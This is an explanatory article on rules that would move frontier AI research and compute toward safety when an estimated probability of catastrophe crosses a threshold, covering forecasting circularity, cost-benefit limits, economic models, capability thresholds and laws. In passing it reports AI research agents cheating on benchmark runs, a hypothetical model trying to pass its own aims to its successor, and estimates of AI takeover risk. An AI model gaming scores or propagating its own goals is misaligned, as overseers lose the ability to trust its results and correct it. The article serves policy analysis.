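# Using estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe to trigger a shift of AI research toward safety

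## Moving AI research toward safety when a risk estimate rises

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each has to decide how much of its research goes into making its systems more capable and how much into making them safe, which means keeping them under human control and hard to misuse. A developer could settle part of that decision in advance by promising to move a stated amount of research from capability to safety once the estimated probability of a catastrophe passes a set level. A regulator could impose the same rule on every developer. A condition that commits someone in advance to a stated action is called a trigger. People disagree about whether estimates of the probability of catastrophe are reliable enough to use as triggers.

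### What a developer allocates

Research at a frontier lab uses human researchers, AI agents that do research, and compute (in practice, hours on specialized chips). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* splits the work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research proper (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Agents now do much of the engineering. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged.

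AI agents can also do safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of them the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Spending on compute can therefore increase the amount of safety research done on well-posed problems, but this does not by itself make AI safe.

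A shift toward safety research would probably run out of well-posed problems, and of people able to judge the answers, before it ran out of money. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). One percent of that would pay for more than five thousand projects the size of the supervision experiment.

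Labor and compute are also of little use without each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If safety research followed the same formula, five times the compute with the same labor would roughly double its output, while five times as much of both would multiply it by five. This is a reason to count people, agents and chips together in the safety share, the fraction of a developer's research labor and compute that goes into making AI safe.

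Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated. The company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This estimate covers one company for one week, relies on the company's own classification of its work, and excludes the compute used to serve customers.

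### What raising the safety share involves

The most concrete picture of a shift comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish audited accounts of their compute and then move it away from capabilities research. They give an invented but detailed example, in percent of all compute:

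| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The remaining percent or two is customer use that feeds back into training. Non-capabilities research makes up about 6 percent of the two research rows before the shift, close to Anthropic's real figure, and about 37 percent after it. That share grows sixfold, but safety-related compute less than triples, because most of the change comes from shrinking capabilities research and giving the chips to customers. A rule that specifies only a share therefore doesn't determine how much new safety work anyone does.

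If total research instead stayed the same size and the safety share rose from 6 to 30 percent, about 16 percentage points of compute in the example would move from capabilities to safety. That would cut capabilities compute by roughly a quarter. By Tadepalli's formula, capabilities progress would slow by only about 12 percent if the researchers and agents stayed where they were, and by about a quarter if they moved in proportion to the compute.

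The compute could also come from customers. Gan (2026) compares the two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of a lab during a period of very fast progress. Taking compute from capabilities research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also lengthens the exposure at each level of capability, whereas taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' compute alone would not be enough to bring safety research to a 30 percent share, because that would need about 23 more percentage points and customers have only 19.

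Someone also has to decide what counts as safety research. This is difficult because some work, such as better methods for getting a model to follow instructions, makes a model both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean classify anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also has safety benefits, and they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. A developer under pressure to reach 30 percent could get part of the way by relabeling projects. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the longer web version of the proposal, suggests that each disclosure describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn in proportion to their compute, and that an outside auditor verify the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. An auditor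 could then distinguish a share of 30 percent from one of 6 percent, but not 6 percent from 10 percent. Labor is harder to audit than compute, which Anthropic describes as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

### Redirecting, halting and withholding

Redirecting research is milder than halting it, because capabilities work continues with fewer resources while the freed labor and chips go to a specified use. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) similarly distinguishes a pause, which temporarily stops progress, from "pacing", which sets its speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports slowing down but calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees.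 In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he wants AI research paused as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement.

Withholding a release also differs from redirecting research, because a developer can keep a model off the market while its researchers continue at full speed. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes schemes in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it fails. Westover objects, among other things, that some dangers don't depend on release, since thieves can steal a lab's algorithms, and that the check may come too late. Redirection acts earlier, by changing the inputs to research.

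Some measures that sound like a halt barely slow research. Anthropic has said it will delay a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. He expects a longer delay if each new model has to wait 14 days before it may help with AI research. That would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept up the practice throughout. These estimates come from one group's forecasting model, but their direction is plausible.

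### A complete rule

Here is a trigger with all its parts:

> If the estimated probability of harm *H* by date *T*, assuming present plans continue, exceeds *p\**, the safety share rises from *a* to *b* and stays there until the estimate falls below a lower level *q*.

As an example, let *H* be an event in which AI systems cause at least a million deaths, and let *T* be three years after the date of each estimate. Let *p\** be 20 percent, *q* 15 percent, *a* 6 percent and *b* 30 percent. Only the 6 percent comes from a real company. The rest are round numbers chosen for the example, and nobody has recommended them.

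The definition of the event must specify how large the harm is and what causes it, or two forecasters with the same beliefs will report different numbers. It must also suit whoever the rule binds. A regulator who binds every developer can use harm from any AI system. A single company that adopted the rule alone might find that its own shift barely moved the estimate, because most of the risk came from its rivals. It would do better to define *H* as harm from its own systems.

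Each estimate should cover the same length of time, starting from the date it is made. Suppose the risk is 25 percent over three years and spread evenly. With a fixed end date, the estimate made when one year remains would be only about 9 percent, and the shift toward safety would end even though the risk per year had not changed.

The trigger needs a regular estimate of the risk, which could come from the developer's own risk team, a regulator, a panel of outside forecasters or perhaps an AI model. In the running example, an outside panel reports its median estimate every quarter. Reporting much more often would be hard. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the speed of Anthropic's research in 2026, it worked from internal data that the company supplied over about eleven weeks. But a quarter may still be slow, given METR's estimate, reported in *Anthropic is rapidly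 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

The limit *p\** is the level of risk that justifies the cost of the shift. The developer has to specify what share of research resources will go to safety, the deadline for reaching that share and where the resources will come from, for the reasons given in the compute example. Ending the shift only when the estimate falls to a set level below *p\** keeps the developer from moving teams back and forth each time the estimate fluctuates around 20 percent.

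In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). A rule that shifts research toward safety when a risk estimate rises makes safety progress, and to some extent capability restraint, depend on risk evaluation, so errors in the evaluation affect both.

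### Why the forecaster must leave the trigger out

The rule fails without the clause "assuming present plans continue." Numbers from one version of Gan's model can illustrate why. He assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe if the lab goes at full speed, and taking extra compute from customers and using it early for safety lowers that to 14 percent. The catastrophe in his model is an abstract event, but here the two numbers stand for the risk of *H* without the shift and with it.

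Suppose a forecaster who knows about the trigger has to estimate the plain probability of *H*. She reasons that the risk without a shift is 25 percent, which is over the limit of 20 percent, so the developer will shift its research and the risk will fall to 14 percent. She reports 14 percent. Since this is below the limit, the developer does nothing, and the actual risk is 25 percent. If she anticipates this and reports 25 percent instead, the developer shifts its research and the risk is 14 percent, so her report is wrong again, even though she has made no error about AI.

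In general, let *r₀* be the risk without the shift, *r₁* the risk with it, and *π* the forecaster's probability that the trigger fires. The plain forecast is

*r* = *π r₁* + (1 − *π*) *r₀*.

The rule is wanted for cases where a shift would bring the risk back under the limit (*r₁* < *p\** < *r₀*), but in those cases neither *π* = 1 nor *π* = 0 agrees with what the developer then does. A forecaster who is unsure whether the developer will keep its promise can settle on a value in between. With the figures above, a 5 in 11 chance of a shift gives a risk estimate of exactly 20 percent. But many different pairs of risks can produce that estimate, and the developer mainly learns from it how likely the forecaster thinks it is to keep its promise. This circularity doesn't arise when both risks are above the limit, because the trigger fires whatever the forecaster expects, or when both are below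 it, because the trigger never fires.

Asking the panel only for *r₀*, the probability of *H* if the safety share stays at *a*, avoids this loop. The panel should also ignore any other reactions to its estimate. If a forecaster lowers her estimate because she expects a high one to frighten governments into acting, the estimate again depends on its own effects. She should still account for the safety progress that a 6 percent share would bring.

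The same instruction must apply when the developer decides whether to end the shift. Suppose that after the shift the panel reads "present plans" as the new plans, with 30 percent on safety. Its estimate drops at once to 14 percent, which is below *q*. The developer moves everyone back, the risk returns to 25 percent, and the trigger fires again next quarter. To avoid this, the panel must keep estimating what the risk would be if the share went back to 6 percent that day, so that the estimate falls only when the extra research has produced lasting results.

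Tying the estimate to stated plans also answers an objection from Amodei, who rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. But once the estimate triggers a shift toward safety research, the future the panel described does not come about, and nobody can check the forecast against events.

Shifting research toward safety may also reduce the risk too little. In another version of his model, Gan assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed, which the extra safety compute lowers to 51 percent. The trigger would fire under the running rule, but the remaining risk would still be more than twice what the rule permits. The rule therefore needs a second limit at which the developer halts development.

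### Whether anyone has adopted such a rule

As of early December 2026, no developer or regulator appears to have adopted a rule that shifts research toward safety when a risk estimate rises, though parts of such a rule exist separately. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risk, as voluntary, and such frameworks have mostly tied their safeguards to what a system can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does assess the danger, but it gives its main conclusions in words. It rates expected harm from known misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) as "low", and a severe, pervasive and undetected form as "very unlikely", so readers cannot tell whether the risk has passed a threshold such as 20 percent. The company also sets itself safety goals, but ties them to dates instead of risk levels. Anthropic's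 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards by January 1, 2027, which the company met in October. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, which is a kind of trigger but has no numerical threshold and no outside estimator.

The closest proposal, from the AI Futures Project, would require developers to give minimum shares of compute to customers and to transparent safety research, and would set a monthly ceiling on risk, according to Gan's summary. Its minimum for safety research is fixed, whereas the running rule would raise the safety share in response to an estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research first requires verified accounts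 of how compute is used. A trigger on the safety share would require them too.

People who take the danger of AI catastrophe seriously disagree about whether estimates of its probability should trigger a shift toward safety research. Some would act on the probability directly, as in the running rule. Others would use it only to choose a trigger that is easier to measure, such as a test of what an AI system can do. A third group would keep such probabilities out of decisions altogether, because they think nobody can estimate them well enough.

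## The case for acting on an explicit probability

Defenders of a rule like the running example, in which a panel's estimate of 20 percent moves research to safety, argue that a developer who trains a more capable model accepts some chance of disaster whether or not anybody writes that chance down. Outsiders can dispute the number more easily if it is written down. Defenders can make this argument without believing that the panel is good at estimating the probability.

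### What a stated probability adds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists five advantages of a risk threshold, a limit stated as the probability and size of a harm. The most important is that it concerns the harm itself. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and what it can do is a rough guide to how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared.

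The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that companies have more incentive to reduce risk if a regulator limits risk directly than if it limits the compute for capabilities research. For example, choosing an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient would benefit a company under a limit on risk, but not under a limit on compute. Similarly, if a company catches a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, slowing down would probably help, but withdrawing the model would help more, and only a limit on risk would reward the company for withdrawing it.

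Risk thresholds also put different dangers on one scale. A company might allow its models some skill at hacking and some at virology without noticing that the virology limit allows fifty times as many expected deaths. If it states both limits in expected deaths, it can set them equal. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would make this comparison possible even without thresholds.

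The limit ties the estimate to an action, so a company can't commission a worrying estimate and then ignore it. It also makes the company decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone knows the estimate. Suppose a company's risk team reports a 25 percent chance of catastrophe a month before a launch. Without a limit, executives can persuade themselves that 25 percent is tolerable, given what their competitors are doing. If they have published a limit of 20 percent, they have to break it or amend it in public. As Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, a company that can't argue about the limit may then press for a lower estimate instead.

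Finally, a risk threshold lets companies find their own way of staying under it, so a regulator doesn't write today's safety measures into law. A trigger for shifting research toward safety keeps only part of this benefit, because it fixes the response in advance. A developer that could lower the risk faster by withdrawing one model would still have to move its researchers to safety work until the estimate came down.

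An explicit probability also lets people locate a disagreement. A reader who puts the probability of severe, undetected misalignment at 3 percent can't tell whether he disagrees with Anthropic's verdict of "very unlikely". If Anthropic had written 0.1 percent, he could ask which step in its reasoning accounts for the thirtyfold difference. Most work on catastrophic AI risk is qualitative, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that this makes it hard to use for ranking safety measures, setting limits or comparing policies.

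Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because they consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

### Risks that other fields accept

Another argument for explicit probabilities is that they let people compare AI with other dangerous activities, and AI compares badly. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online post, collects numerical limits from fields including dam building and toxicology. American structural standards allow a hospital about a one in ten million chance per year of sudden, widespread failure. A 1 in 16 annual chance of collapse was unacceptable for New York's Citicorp Center. For accidents that kill a thousand people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite.

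The running rule allows far more risk than this. A 20 percent risk over three years is about 7 percent a year, which is about 70,000 times the loosest of those limits, for an event at least a thousand times as deadly. Serious proposals also fall far outside the usual range. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that each company stay below a 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by third-party assessors with employee-level access. It derives this limit by supposing that a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top human experts would carry a 75 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover, that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States, and that three companies would share the remaining risk. The group calls this limit "enormously high" but doubts that companies could easily meet it.

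Risk limits in other fields mostly mark the point above which nobody may build or operate. A limit that only moves some researchers and chips to safety work should be lower, since the response is much milder.

There are two reasons not to simply copy the numbers from other industries. Koessler and colleagues note that no other industry may offer benefits comparable to AI's, which leaves regulators to weigh costs and benefits directly. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that regulators should not ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and that abundant caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates. The comparison is good evidence that AI developers accept too much risk, but weaker evidence that an estimate should decide when they act.

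### The probability at which a shift pays

Weighing costs and benefits directly gives a formula for the limit. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe if present plans continue, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of the shift. Let *r* now stand for the proportional cut in risk that the shift buys, so that *r* = 0.1 turns a 20 percent risk into an 18 percent one. Without the shift, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, and the developer has also paid *C*. The shift is worth making when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

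*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the limit:

*p\** = *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose that the shift costs $10 billion. For a company that spends on compute at Anthropic's rate, moving 16 percent of its compute to safety would use up that sum in about a year and a half. The limit then depends on the loss and on how well the research works:

| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Limit if the shift cuts risk by 10% | Limit if it cuts risk by 1% |
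|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 10% |
| $100 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |

A high probability of catastrophe does not justify shifting research toward safety if that research would barely reduce the risk. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 50 percent chance of happening, spending $10 billion to lower that chance to 49.5 percent would prevent only $5 billion of expected loss.

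A trigger based only on *p* could therefore fire when the shift would do the least good. If the latest safety methods failed, for example, a panel might raise its estimate of *p*, but the failure would also lower *r*. One remedy is to ask the panel for two probabilities, one with the safety share at 6 percent and one with it at 30 percent, and to act when the gap between them exceeds *C*/*L*. For a cost of $10 billion and a loss of $1 trillion, the gap would have to exceed one percentage point. But forecasters would then have to estimate a small difference between two numbers that are each uncertain by much more than that.

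The formula also shows how much one must assume to justify the 20 percent limit in the running rule. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety measures, so a million deaths count as a loss of $10 trillion. With *C* and *r* as in the first column, the limit should be 1 percent. A limit of 20 percent would be right only if the shift cost $200 billion, if it cut the risk by just 0.5 percent of its original level, or if some combination of higher cost and smaller reduction had the same effect.

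For human extinction, the limit falls to about 0.003 percent, because American lives alone, valued at $10 million each, are worth more than $3 quadrillion. Hardly anyone who worries about AI would give an estimate below that, so the trigger would always be on. A regulator who accepted these figures could drop the estimate and require a fixed minimum share of safety research. An estimated probability is useful as a trigger only if estimates could plausibly fall on either side of the limit.

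The limit also depends on whose losses are counted. If a disaster would wipe out a company's entire value of $1 trillion and cost society $100 trillion in total, the company would set its own limit at 10 percent, while the public's limit would be 0.1 percent. This is why Koessler and colleagues want regulators to define the limits if possible. They also describe a common rule in other industries that requires operators above a certain level of risk to keep reducing it until the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If that meant a cost ten times the benefit, every limit in the table would be ten times lower.

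### What economic models recommend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

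In his model, the ratio of spending on risk reduction to consumption should equal the product of three numbers. The first is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. He thinks this is at least 0.01. The second is the risk itself, which he takes to be 1 percent. The third is the value of a person's remaining life, which is about 180 times what that person consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01, spending should be 1.8 percent of consumption.

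In his full model, spending has diminishing returns and the risk arrives after ten years. The baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even if the people deciding care nothing about future generations. If the initial risk is half as large, the best policy is to spend 8.3 percent.

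Jones also finds that the right amount to spend is zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. His approximation of the model can be turned into a threshold like *p\**. At his baseline effectiveness, spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is above about a third of one percent. If spending were a tenth as effective, the risk would have to be above about 3 percent.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents another economic model, in which a benevolent planner decides whether to develop AI that would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. The planner goes ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If nobody can stop the technology, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if its probability is around 1 percent, the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. But the model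 assumes that this spending eliminates the risk completely (*r* = 1 in the notation above), which no research program can guarantee.

Both models give strong reason to think the loss is large enough to justify heavy spending when the probability of catastrophe is modest, but neither includes evidence about how much risk the spending would remove. Jones calls his lower bound on effectiveness "plausible" and varies it widely.

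### Whether more safety research lowers the risk

Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. In his other model, risk falls from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.32 and 0.44. But he fitted that model to the AI Futures Project's judgment that a more careful regime could bring a 75 percent risk down to 40 percent, so his figures largely reproduce that judgment. He also assumes sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the share of compute for safety from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half the learning at the 5 percent share would happen with no dedicated compute.

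The best experimental evidence concerns smaller problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents worked mainly on small open models with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions didn't count.

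The agents improved the scores for all ten behaviors. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them persisted when another AI system probed the models in open-ended conversations. Agents that tried to improve scores on only one benchmark got results that didn't generalize.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison is biased toward the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and because each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. The cost was about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. The agents cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 monitored runs, for instance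 by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

These results strongly suggest that safety research achieves something and that a developer who moved compute into it could put that compute to use. Estimating *r* from them also requires an assumption about how much of the catastrophe risk comes from behavior that benchmarks can measure. If a fifth of the risk does, and research halves that fifth, then *r* is 0.1. If nearly all of the risk comes from systems that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, *r* could be close to zero whatever the benchmark results. Chen and colleagues say that reducing ten measured failures does not establish overall alignment.

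AI agents are also much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models shown pairs of research proposals preferred the same one as experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for a human expert. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test understated the ability of both the people and the model, since the people seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used little computation and had no web search. Even so, people who can choose good projects would probably remain scarce, so the first few percentage points of extra safety research are likely to reduce the risk more than the last few.

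### Whether redirecting needs less certainty than halting

A shift of research to safety seems easier to justify than a halt, because a developer can move the research back if the alarm proves false. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, similarly recommends that policymakers prefer measures that do little harm, or bring other benefits, if the risks of automated AI research turn out to be small. Once that research crossed a danger threshold, IFP would want the government to encourage companies to move compute and talent toward safety or toward spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP also worries that without preparation, public alarm could lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centers.

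The formula for *p\** supports this argument only in part, because *p\** depends on a measure's cost divided by its effect. A cheap measure that does little can need as high a probability as an expensive one that does a lot. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, a shift that costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worth making when the probability is above 1 percent, and so is a halt that costs $90 billion and cuts the risk by nine tenths. If the shift cut the risk by only a hundredth, it would need a probability above 10 percent, and the halt would be easier to justify.

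Reversibility is still an advantage. A developer who reviews the shift each quarter commits only that quarter's cost, about $1.6 billion of compute for a company of Anthropic's size, and can stop when better evidence arrives. Because a catastrophe can't be undone, this is a reason to act even on a doubtful estimate, provided that a single quarter of extra safety research achieves something.

The time capabilities research loses to a shift is harder to recover. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that halves the share of compute it gives to capabilities finishes an 18-month period of development about four months late. If a lab spent a year entirely on safety, its compute would keep growing, so it could then follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It would still reach every milestone a year late.

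Delay also postpones the benefits that better AI could bring, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. Suppose that advanced AI would be worth $1 trillion a year to the world and that the shift delays it by three months. The cost of the shift rises from $10 billion to $260 billion, and the limit for a $10 trillion harm rises from 1 percent to 26 percent. The value of the lost months can therefore far exceed the bill for compute. Jones reports that in his earlier work, fairly large risks were worth taking if AI would itself reduce mortality. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases soon could accept the whole argument for a trigger and still set the limit high.

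Rivals weaken the case further. If a company is responsible for a third of the total risk and cuts its own part by 30 percent, the total falls by only 10 percent. It falls by less, and could even rise, if a more reckless company takes the lead. The AI Futures Project considers this objection for countries. It puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. It adds that as long as American companies remain easy to steal from, racing ahead may give China the results. This is a reasonable answer if a regulator binds every American developer at once, but a much weaker one if a company shifts alone.

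A one-year delay may be too short even for a country. Gan combines a risk limit close to the proposed 1 percent a month with a maximum delay of 12 months. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without extra protection, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even with every chip working on safety, and the lab also has to develop the model within the 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no allocation of compute could satisfy both limits.

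## The case for triggering on something easier to measure

A developer can limit risk by working out in advance which observable condition would push the risk past a set limit, and promising to act when that condition appears. It would then need to estimate the probability of catastrophe only when choosing the condition, instead of asking a panel for a new estimate every quarter. Under this approach, the running rule would raise the safety share from 6 to 30 percent if an AI system could do a specified task.

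### From a tolerable risk to an observable condition

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first define a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds (limits on what a model can do), and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Setting capability thresholds this way requires a risk model, which breaks a harm into the steps that lead to it. For example, a model's skill at giving weapons instructions might help a terrorist group acquire a biological weapon, which might then kill people. The company estimates how the risk grows with the skill and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the risk threshold without added safeguards. Since nobody can list every route from a general-purpose technology to disaster, Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important ones.

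Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 percent chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. Its risk team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a serious attacker will try in a given year, and a 20 percent chance that society's defenses will fail to stop an attack the model has made feasible. Let *m* be the probability that the model supplies what the attacker lacks. The yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × *m*, or a tenth of *m*, so it reaches 1 percent when *m* is 10 percent. The company then looks for a test result that corresponds to an *m* of 10 percent and uses that result as the trigger.

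Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because the harm may be unlikely if attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defenses.

Triggering on an observable condition also avoids the circularity of a plain forecast, because a model's test score doesn't depend on whether the developer plans to respond to it, as a forecast of catastrophe does. Only the team that sets the threshold still has to assume that present plans will continue.

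If estimates of AI risk become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should arguably play an increasingly direct role. Even now, they would use risk thresholds directly to some extent as a check, in case a capability threshold is in the wrong place or goes out of date. A company whose risk estimate exceeded the limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or test the model more deeply. They leave open how reliable the estimates would have to be before a company based any decision on them alone.

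### Support among developers and experts

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, also favors capability thresholds for now. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. There is little comparable data for AI, which may fail in new ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than training compute is. It concedes that these thresholds may not account for how people will use a system after its release. The Forum's point about missing data holds even though its members have an interest in rules they can easily comply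 with.

Experts outside the companies are less clearly in favor. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

| Statement | Mean rating |
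|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a system | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

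These experts preferred using risk thresholds directly, as one consideration among several, to using them indirectly. They were evenly balanced on using them as a strict rule, which is how a trigger works, and Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates. Capabilities may be easier to measure than risk, but the experts were almost equally worried about the difficulty of measuring them. The claim that a lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to use scored 1.23, and the claim that the limits of model testing make capability thresholds hard to use scored 1.21.

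Private-sector respondents were neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else tended to agree (0.70). A company that doesn't base its capability thresholds on risk thresholds has more freedom over where to set them.

The survey is limited evidence for a research trigger. None of its 98 statements was a proposal to move research from capabilities to safety, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The answers also predate two years of rapid progress.

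### What laws and company frameworks trigger on

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless they took adequate precautions. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or a mixture, and most chose capabilities.

Lawmakers have relied on compute to decide which models and developers to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and explain how they use those tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Adding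 estimates of risk to the tiers is optional.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets numerical thresholds for the size of the harm but not for its probability. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

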